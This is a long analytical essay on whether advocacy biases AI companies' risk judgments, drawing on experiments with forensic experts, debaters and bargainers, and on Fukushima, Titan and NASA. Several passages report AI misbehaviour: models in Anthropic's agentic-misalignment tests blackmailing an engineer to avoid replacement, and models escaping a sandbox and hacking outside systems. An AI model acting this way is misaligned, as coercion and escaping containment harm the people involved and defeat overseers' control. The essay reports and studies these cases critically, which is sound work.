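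It is sensible to search for the conditions in which a model fails, as engineers do with bridges and engines. A model with millions of users will be used in many strange situations, some of which users will create deliberately. But people get an exaggerated picture of the danger when they hear about the one alarming test and not the 199 dull ones. Reporters have little reason to cover the dull tests, and a researcher who wants officials to act has little reason to mention them.

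Alarming results can also help sell the product, because a model that can hack a bank must be good with software. *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, from Fortune (2026), calls fear "pretty effective marketing". LeCun, by contrast, thinks talk of extinction is the worst marketing campaign imaginable, because it terrifies the public and harms the industry. Both could be right, since a warning that impresses investors and corporate customers may also turn a town against a new data center.

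### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's best-known frightening result came from a test of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Researchers gave the model the role of an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails showed that an engineer was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced.

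A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80 percent. The behavior was therefore not limited to Anthropic's models or its training methods.

One objection is that the models recognized a contrived story and played the part it seemed to call for. Anthropic checked for this by prompting Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. Simple play-acting would predict the opposite, but the result isn't conclusive because a model's stated belief may not reflect what caused its behavior.

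In 2026 a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Critics can reasonably take this as confirmation that Anthropic sets out to frighten officials.

The experiment's purpose doesn't make its result false, just as a fire-safety film can be accurate even if its makers picked the sofa that burned fastest. The experiment supports a limited claim, that under some conditions several leading models would harm someone to avoid replacement or protect a goal. Anthropic published its methods so that others could check that claim, and the models' behavior didn't depend on why the researchers had chosen the scenario.

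Researchers who want a vivid scenario will pass over duller ones, so the 96 percent figure is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people. Anthropic stated that it had seen no such behavior in real use. An official who heard only the story could easily think the danger was much greater than the researchers did.

The result also didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 4. Its staff evidently thought they could use the finding as a warning about future systems and still judge the present one safe enough to sell.

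### GPT-2 and Mythos

Alarm most clearly distorts a decision when it leads a company to hold back a model that would have done little harm. Critics often say OpenAI did this in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

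OpenAI had presented the staged release partly as an experiment in how to publish powerful models, and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Waiting did fairly little harm, and it was reasonable to worry about this kind of misuse, since later models did make convincing fake text easy to produce. But GPT-2 was much less dangerous than the publicity suggested. OpenAI had no commercial product to promote at the time, although it set up its for-profit arm a month later and needed to attract investors. Amodei worked there and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so skeptics could easily compare the two cases when his own company held back a model seven years later.

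That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said in the system card that it decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in its capabilities. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave access to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

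Security specialists disagreed about the announcement. Kudelski Security's *A reasoned take on Mythos for security leaders* called much of the talk about models being too powerful to release "a publicity stunt" that OpenAI had already tried with GPT-2. The firm added that a company's incentive to exaggerate doesn't make its claims false. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called the model "legitimately impressive" at finding bugs, but thought the security industry was overreacting, as it often does when attackers get new tools. Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

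The case for caution was much stronger for Mythos than it had been for GPT-2. A program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, but nobody in 2019 could check how much fake news GPT-2 would eventually cause. The UK AI Security Institute also provided outside evidence, reporting that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's test of breaking into a network from start to finish.

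Anthropic did not give up all the revenue. It set a price for partners of $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, though it also committed $100 million in free credits. In June, two months after announcing Mythos, it released a public model, Fable 5. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the release does not necessarily mean, as a skeptic might conclude, that the danger had never been very great. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the next public version, Fable 5.1, was the same model as the Mythos 5.1 offered to vetted users, but with stricter safeguards.

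The warning also influenced the government. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* recounts that in May the administration met the heads of five technology companies to discuss Mythos and proposed mandatory vetting before release, modeled on drug approval. The proposal is close to the approval system that Sacks opposes. The episode shows how persuasive a company's warning can be, but officials were responding to an ability that outsiders had tested.

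### Distant dangers and the product in hand

Safety researchers had warned for years that capable models might escape their test environments, and events in July 2026 supported that warning. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

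LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but that wouldn't show that the models are harmless, because developers need good containment precisely when a model might exploit a gap. His explanation also fits poorly with his charge of paranoia, because by his own account companies full of people who feared runaway AI had neglected basic security.

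The same people can exaggerate distant dangers and understate immediate ones because warning about each has different consequences. A researcher who says that AI might destroy humanity in ten years doesn't delay anyone's launch, and colleagues may admire the seriousness. Nobody can check the forecast soon, so exaggerating it carries little risk of embarrassment. But saying that this month's sandbox is unsafe creates work for a particular team and may cause the company to fall behind its competitors.

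Distant danger also makes the company's mission seem more important, whereas a flaw in its current model suggests the company may be less careful than its staff believe. Anthropic first blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration, which fits this pattern, as does Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that the company neglects present harms. But Anthropic has also acted on nearer dangers. Amodei confirmed in November that it had pushed back releases and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, at a time when many employees thought its strongest internal models were unsafe to release.

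Under the formula for deciding on a delay, exaggerating danger can make a company less careful if staff exaggerate some estimates more than others. If they double their estimates of their own system's risk, the rival's risk and the benefit of extra safety work, both sides of the formula double and the decision stays the same. But suppose they double only the rival's risk, from 16 to 32 percent, in the earlier example where a delay lowers their own system's risk by 2 points. The expected increase in risk from losing the lead then rises from 1.2 points to 4.4, while the expected reduction from waiting stays at 1.6, so they would press on despite being more afraid of AI than before.

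## Whether arguing for a project changes what its advocates believe

People who argue for a project usually believed in it beforehand, so comparing advocates with skeptics can't show whether arguing changed their beliefs. Researchers can test this by assigning people a side at random.

### Forensic experts hired by one side

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists, many of them hired by the prosecution or the defense, about how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether it matters who hires these experts. They gave 118 experienced practitioners free training on two common risk scales in exchange for agreeing to return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each, supposedly for a state agency. The 108 who returned each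 spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defense. They then all scored the same files, and only four guessed that the job was an experiment.

The Psychopathy Checklist, a 40-point scale, leaves the scorer a good deal of room for judgment. In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's did. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers matched every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent.

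The gap was smaller on the second scale, the Static-99, which is more standardized. This is discouraging for AI companies, because their early tests gave scores anyone could read, but their more recent decisions depend on staff impressions and estimates.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie emphasized that not every expert was biased. But experience and specialty did not predict which experts would be. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, older experts thought younger ones were most at risk of bias, and younger experts thought the opposite. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's experts were closer to the truth.

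People also choose which side to work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) found signs of this in a survey of 206 forensic psychologists. Most would take death penalty cases from anyone, but 9 percent would work for the defense and not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. This 9 percent opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. In ordinary practice, an expert may lean toward one side before taking the job and lean further after starting it. The same could happen at an AI company that recruits people who believe in its mission.

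A newer experiment found a weaker effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average credibility rating was about 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and about 20 among those working for the defense. The differences among the three groups could have been due to chance.

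The assigned side did affect which evidence participants called most important, with those working for the defense choosing more that cast doubt on the allegation. German experts must rule out every alternative explanation before calling a statement credible, which may have kept the ratings low in all the groups. A strict rule like this may therefore limit bias in the verdict but leave it in the supporting argument. This matters for AI companies' risk reports, because outside readers have little except the argument to go on.

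### Debaters assigned a position by lot

Debating tournaments offer a natural experiment because competitors argue for positions they did not choose. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and randomly assigned teams to support or oppose it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the free movement motion, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the border-free Schengen Area did their country more harm than good.

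Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups had practically identical beliefs about facts relevant to the motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, those supporting the motion gave the facts that helped it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than those opposing it did. Supporters also gave their side a chance of winning most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, that was 5.9 points higher than the chance opponents gave it. Before the debate, the debaters' assigned side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities, one of which was connected to the motion. Preparing an argument seems to have changed what they thought was true more than which causes they supported.

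An hour of debate did not remove the gaps. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterward, so they had been listening, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to 5.1 points, and the gap in confidence at the online tournaments stayed about the same. Most of the gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day. This suggests that a good internal argument may not bring two sides together, although tournament debaters are trying to win, and colleagues may be more willing to concede.

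More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs but no less in their confidence. A community can evidently know about a bias and still have it. When the researchers asked the tournament judges to predict the gap in factual beliefs, the judges overestimated it by about a third.

The researchers found that part of the bias came from how people prepare. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side, then judged the question by those arguments without allowing for how one-sided their search had been. An employee who spends a month writing the case for a release may do the same, even if every argument in the document is sound.

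A 7-point gap is modest, and each side probably differs from a neutral judge by only about half that. But in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay, overestimating a rival's risk by 4 points was enough to reverse the decision.

### Bargainers predicting a judge's award

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of a dispute depend on when they learn which side they are on. They gave 94 people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver after a collision. Participants guessed what the judge had awarded, named a fair settlement, and then negotiated in pairs. Some learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony. The others read it and made both estimates before they learned their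 role.

According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the researchers chose this design because they suspected that people can take in new information in a biased way more easily than they can bias an estimate they have already made. The results supported this. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed much more about what the judge had awarded, and 28 percent of them failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which also tests a remedy, reports that in earlier experiments with the same lawsuit, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average almost twice the drivers'.

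The effect is probably smaller than this experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found that people settled less often when they knew their role first, but the effect was much weaker, and one of their statistical tests moved toward no effect. They also found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements. People who knew their role gave more weight to arguments that helped their side.

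The bargainers had a personal stake in the settlement, which a lawyer or an employee arguing for someone else may not have. Spamann (2024) notes that the roles of party and advocate may work differently, and that practicing lawyers also overrate their own side's chances. But lawyers choose their cases, so this evidence has the same weakness as any comparison of advocates with skeptics. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012) describes an experiment by Dan Simon and colleagues in which participants were assigned roles but had a reason to be neutral, because they expected to help the judge write an opinion afterward. When the researchers asked for their own verdicts, participants still favored their assigned side.

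At an AI company, staff who work on a model for months before anyone tests it are like the bargainers who knew their role before reading. An outsider who sees the test results before hearing the company's case for release is closer to those who learned their role afterward.

### Researchers who favor a therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often favor one treatment, sometimes because they invented it or trained in it. This preference is called researcher allegiance. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preferences and trial results. Allegiance therefore accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in results.

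These researchers were not randomly assigned their preferences, and they may have come to favor certain therapies after seeing that they work. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, by Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, addresses this objection. The same doubt applies to AI company staff, who chose their employer.

The strength of the correlation in the meta-analyses depended partly on whether the reviewers themselves believed in allegiance bias. People who study motivated reasoning in AI companies should expect others to suspect a similar bias in their results.

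### How far pay explains the gaps

The four studies' results are easier to compare in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Which side had hired the expert | Up to 0.85 |
| Babcock and colleagues, 1995 | Whether bargainers knew their role before reading | 0.93 for the predicted award (0.39 when repeated) |
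| Schwardmann and colleagues | Which side the debater had to argue | 0.26 for facts, 0.23 for confidence |
| Munder and colleagues | Which therapy the researchers favored | About 0.54, converted from the correlation |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a prosecution expert picked at random would give the higher score about 73 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.26, that would fall to about 57 percent. The debaters are the best guide to what to expect outside the laboratory, because there were hundreds of them and they were skilled at something they did regularly.

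The forensic experts earned the same fee on both sides, so the amount of pay can't explain why they disagreed. Some may have hoped for more work from the lawyer, and the lawyer also gave each group a one-sided introduction. The experiment can't separate these influences from the effect of simply having a side.

Money is a less likely explanation for the debaters' results. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for winning debates, under a rule that made honest answers the most profitable. If a debater assigned a statement probability *p*, the chance of winning the prize was 1 − (1 − *p*)² when the statement was true and 1 − *p*² when it was false. At the online tournaments, the researchers raised the prize for some questions from 5 euros to 50. The larger prize had no clear effect on the bias, although the debaters' expected winnings were about 2 euros lower than those of the judges,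 who had no side to argue. Status and the wish to win are more plausible motives.

In the bargaining experiment, the settlement determined how much participants took home, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their role from the effect of money. Participants could lose only a one-dollar bonus by guessing wrong about the judge, so wishful thinking cost them little. The psychotherapy studies don't isolate pay either, because a researcher whose therapy does well may gain money, reputation or the satisfaction of being right.

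Paying people to persuade others can change what they themselves believe. Schwardmann and van der Weele describe their earlier laboratory work in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). They told some people that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. This made those people more confident about their own scores, even when they were betting on being right, and confidence in turn made people more persuasive. In another experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues list, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. But the debaters' beliefs changed without any payment for winning. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on a company sale, advisers' private estimates were biased even when they earned a flat fee.

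### Fukushima and the safety myth

A company that has promised the public that its technology is safe is also an advocate, but its problem is partly different, because any new precaution may seem to contradict that promise. The Fukushima disaster is the best-documented example.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off northeastern Japan disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. The water disabled most of the emergency generators and switching equipment. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not keep the reactors cool without power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

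TEPCO had been warned about a wave of this size. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the coast, including the stretch facing Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated from the panel's assessment that a wave could reach up to 15.7 meters at the plant, which was prepared for less than 6. They briefed Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, who decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the question further. TEPCO built no new sea wall in the meantime. It gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

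Many people in Japan blame the 2011 Fukushima accident on a "safety myth", the belief that a severe accident could not happen in a Japanese nuclear plant. Utilities and the government had spread this belief for decades, largely to persuade towns to accept reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that the plants' operators had accepted it themselves, and that neither regulators nor the government had challenged it.

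In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear disaster "manmade". It found that TEPCO and its regulators had worked together to resist stricter rules. Both worried that new requirements would cast doubt on their past assurances and help people who were suing to close plants.

TEPCO at first argued in its defense that nobody could have foreseen such a large tsunami. It changed its account in October 2012 and set out the new one in its *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* of March 2013. It admitted that managers had assumed the plants were already safe enough, and had feared that adding protection against severe accidents would make local people think the existing plants were dangerous. That could have strengthened the antinuclear movement and the lawsuits, and regulators might have closed plants until the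 work was finished.

This admission describes two failures. Managers who thought the plants were already safe had come to believe the company's message. Managers who feared what a sea wall would imply may have known the risk was real and worried about saying so. The public promise contributed to both failures, but only the first involved a change of belief like the debaters'. The admission doesn't show how many managers were in each group or in both.

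The admission also deserves some caution as evidence. TEPCO wrote it under an outside committee's oversight while trying to regain enough trust to restart another plant, and apologizing for a bad culture may be easier than apologizing for particular decisions. But the admission was also awkward to make while the company faced lawsuits.

Japanese courts have disagreed about how seriously executives should have taken the 2008 calculation. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, ruling that the executives could not have been expected to see the danger as urgent. Money is another possible explanation, since a sea wall would have been expensive and an earthquake in 2007 had already closed TEPCO's largest plant.

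Two other plants help show how much the promise mattered. The Onagawa plant was closer to the center of the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of similar height, but its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea. The owner chose that height before the plant existed, when a higher site didn't contradict anything it had said about safety. The safety myth explains less about the Tokai plant, farther south. Its owner gave the public the same assurances, but still raised the wall around the seawater pumps after a local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was nearly finished in March 2011, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept running. Evidently companies could still make such improvements, though the safety myth made them awkward.

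### Titan

TEPCO was a large bureaucracy in which many people shared responsibility. OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its chief executive and co-founder, Stockton Rush, did most of the promoting and made most of the safety judgments. He was aboard the company's submersible Titan when it imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people inside.

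The US Coast Guard published its investigation in August 2025. Titan's hull was made of carbon fiber, which no other company used for a passenger submersible at such depths, and OceanGate did not have it independently certified. Rush publicly argued that outside certification would slow innovation. He had the last word on engineering and operations, and the investigators found that the board did not effectively check him. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he reported problems with the hull. The investigators concluded that the company used such dismissals, and the threat of more, to discourage others from raising concerns.

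OceanGate had told customers that sensors on Titan's hull would warn the crew before the hull failed. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced, and the sensor readings changed on later dives. Rush thought the hull had shifted in its frame. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had misread its data and should have taken Titan out of service after the bang. OceanGate kept diving, then left the vessel outdoors over a Canadian winter.

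Rush risked his own life in Titan, so he almost certainly believed it was safe enough to dive in and wasn't only lying to customers. But nobody knows what he would have believed if his job had been to inspect Titan instead of selling trips in it. He may have been unusually willing to take risks before he founded the company. OceanGate was also short of money by 2023 and had asked some employees to accept late pay, which gave him another reason to keep diving. The case is famous because it ended in disaster, and nobody investigates founders who promoted their own designs and turned out to be right.

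The resemblance to AI companies is limited, but their chief executives also both promote the technology and decide whether it is safe enough. At Anthropic, an internal team gives the chief executive a written criticism and a second officer takes part in the decision, whereas Rush had driven out some of the people who might have done this for him. But AI executives have fewer chances to learn from physical evidence. A competent analyst could have recognized the warning from Titan's hull, while many warnings about AI models are much more ambiguous.

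### Research and lobbying at AI companies

No AI company has had a disaster that gave investigators access to its internal records, so most of the evidence about advocacy at these companies comes from disputes over what they publish. One such dispute is about OpenAI's research on how AI affects the economy.

In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months. Four people familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI could do to the economy, such as lost jobs. One of the members who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company.

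Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he thought OpenAI was more than a research institution because it also put AI into the world, so it should build solutions as well as describe problems. A spokesperson told Wired that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened its research, which included possible disruption.

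The complaint in the report was about which results the company would publish, and nobody accused the team of falsifying any. Selection alone can mislead people badly. Suppose a team finishes ten sound studies, five reassuring and five worrying. If the company publishes the five reassuring studies and one worrying study, 83 percent of its published studies are reassuring, compared with half of the studies the team finished. Executives who rely on the published work would get the same distorted picture as the public, much as the debaters misjudged a question after collecting arguments for one side.

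But the people who did the unpublished research still knew what they had found, and some of them left. The dispute is therefore better evidence of pressure on what OpenAI tells the public than of a change in what its researchers believe. It is also about jobs and growth, and a company that is defensive about unemployment might still be strict about dangerous models.

Anthropic's letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, presented misconfiguration and misaligned goals as alternative explanations for Claude's hacking of outsiders, but both could be true. A mistake in the setup could explain how Claude was able to reach outside systems, but people would still need to examine why it attacked them, a question the letter made seem settled.

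Anthropic wrote to the legislators as an interested party, since Congress could regulate it and it was circulating its own draft bill. Staff could have come to prefer the harmless explanation while preparing the letter, just as debaters' views shifted in 15 minutes, or they could just as easily have had doubts and left them out. Neither Calvin's list of criticisms nor Amodei's reply shows what the writers privately thought.

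Mowshowitz understood Amodei's concession about the letter to mean that a company should expect some errors, because the right number of mistakes is not zero. That is a reasonable way to run a business, but mistakes that come from advocacy should mostly favor the company, while ordinary haste should produce errors in both directions. Telling which pattern holds would require more than one letter. Someone would have to collect the company's corrections over several years and count how many made its systems look more dangerous than it had first stated.

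### When a promise makes a company more careful

Publicly urging caution can also make the speaker more careful. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994), Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues had college students record a speech urging others to practice safe sex, and asked some of the speakers to recall times when they had not done so themselves. Afterward, 83 percent of the students who had done both bought condoms, compared with half or fewer in the other groups. Giving the speech had much less effect on students who weren't reminded that their own conduct didn't match their advice.

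Something similar may happen to companies whose critics keep reminding them of their promises. Calvin could make his list only because Anthropic had said so much about safety. Amodei told him that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism nearly every day.

Anthropic has also kept a promise even though doing so had some drawbacks. Its safety framework originally required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In May 2025 the company applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was that capable, though it had not concluded that it was. Without the published threshold, staff would have found it easier to argue for waiting for clearer evidence.

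The same month, however, Anthropic narrowed one of the requirements. Its security no longer had to stop employees from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if they already had access to systems that handle them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to the change. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, because protecting against insiders is very difficult, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can change it just before it applies.

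The wording of a promise probably matters a great deal. TEPCO and its industry told people that the plants were safe, so a new sea wall looked like an admission that they weren't. Anthropic told people that it would add safeguards as its models became more capable, so adding them showed that it was keeping its word. An AI company that tells the public its current model is safe is more like TEPCO, because every later precaution gives people reason to ask why it wasn't there before.

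One weakness of a conditional promise is that the company must first decide that the condition has been met, and an advocate may be slow to do so. TEPCO had the 15.7-meter estimate for almost three years and was still studying whether to accept it.

### From one advocate to a whole company

In the experiments, having to argue for one side shifted many individuals' honest estimates toward it, including those of trained experts, and hearing the opposing arguments didn't reliably shift them back. This probably applies to employees who write the case for releasing a model, because nothing in the experiments depended on the subject being law or politics. The size of the shift is much less certain. The debaters spent 15 minutes on a position before moving to another, whereas an employee may defend the same project for years. Longer advocacy could produce a larger shift, or employees could correct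 themselves as they learn more about the model.

A shared bias can also matter more in a company's combined judgment than in any one employee's. Suppose each of 25 testers makes a random error of about 10 points when estimating a risk, and all of them also lean 3.5 points toward approval. Averaging their estimates cuts the typical random error to 2 points but leaves the full 3.5-point lean. Adding testers with the same role wouldn't reduce the lean, which would shrink only if some testers had a different role, or none.

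Companies can also fail in ways that individuals don't. TEPCO could avoid building a wall even if most of its engineers believed the calculation, because managers feared how the public would interpret the wall. OpenAI could publish a one-sided set of studies even if all its economists were impartial. These failures come from what an organization does with its members' beliefs, so experiments on individual belief provide little evidence about how common they are.

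An AI company could settle part of this question with an experiment. Before a release, it could randomly assign some employees to write the case for going ahead and others to write the case against, then ask everyone privately for numerical estimates of the risk. The main obstacle is finding enough participants. With one estimate per person, the company would need about 250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap as small as the debaters'. A gap as large as the forensic experts' would require only about 22 per group. Anthropic has enough employees for the larger version, but far fewer know enough about safety testing to make the results meaningful, so it would probably have to repeat a smaller experiment over several releases.

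The effect of public promises is harder to test, because nobody will randomly assign companies to make them, but dated private estimates of the risk would still help. If testifying to Congress or reassuring customers changes what executives believe, their estimates should fall afterward. If executives are only choosing their words, their estimates should stay the same while their public statements become more reassuring. Companies already have some of the necessary records, and an outside reviewer with access to them could compare what staff wrote in the week before Anthropic's letter with what Congress received.

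## How accurately AI company staff judge their own systems

AI companies have published few testable forecasts, so the clearest evidence on how well insiders judge a technology comes from other organizations.

### NASA's managers and engineers

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in the loss of the shuttle and crew at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lower figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

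Estimates for the main engines varied almost as much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 percent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. The engineers were clearly better judges, but they may have been optimistic too. Decades later, NASA analysts calculated that the early flights had carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10.

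The managers had the most authority over launches but gave the least accurate risk estimates, and Feynman could not tell why their figures were so low. They may have wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding, or believed the figures because they seldom talked frankly with their engineers.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built and tested guidance systems had doubts about the accuracy figures because they knew how much guesswork went into them. Officials who supported the missile program but relied on other people's figures were more confident. Outsiders who distrusted the program or favored a different weapon also had doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the officials the "certainty trough".

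The trough is a sketch based on interviews and documents, and MacKenzie didn't measure anyone's confidence. It also has exceptions. Rocketdyne's engineers built the shuttle's engines and were still far more confident than the engineers at Marshall. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found something similar among climate scientists in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). Some had become attached to the models they built, and colleagues who worked mainly with observations could see the weaknesses better.

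If the trough exists at AI companies, the people who run the tests should have more doubts than the executives and lobbyists who read the summaries. But staff don't divide neatly into makers and users, because the people who build a model also use it all day.

### Prediction markets at Google

In 2005, Google began letting employees bet on the company's future by trading shares in outcomes, such as whether a product would launch on time. They used play money that they could exchange for raffle tickets. A share that paid out only if the launch was on time sold for more when traders thought this was likely, so its price served as a forecast. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz analyzed the trades in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2009).

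A study of Google's internal prediction market found that it was too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. New employees were especially likely to bet on good news, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's stock was rising. The link to the stock price suggests that mood affected the forecasts, because a one-day rise is little help in predicting whether a particular project will finish on time.

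New employees may have been optimistic because they had joined out of enthusiasm, or because they hadn't yet seen many projects slip. The later *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that the optimistic bias shrank over time, and that experienced traders and those who had done well before tended to bet against it. Despite the bias, the prediction markets at Google and two other companies were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts, with average squared errors up to 25 percent smaller.

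Google's employees became more accurate as a group once they had a record of results, which is fairly good news about insiders. But they could see within a few months whether a product had launched, and people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. Some of the similarity may have come from neighbors sharing useful information. Even so, ten neighbors who make the same forecast give a company less evidence than ten people who reached it independently.

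### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR found that skilled people can misjudge how much AI helps them, even right after using it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

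The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40 percent.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent, and it applied to experts working on code they knew very well. The AI tools they used are also long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the original study seemed to finish tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster. The intervals for both estimates included zero.

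METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI, because 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some people also declined to take part for that reason. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that it needed a different kind of experiment to measure how much.

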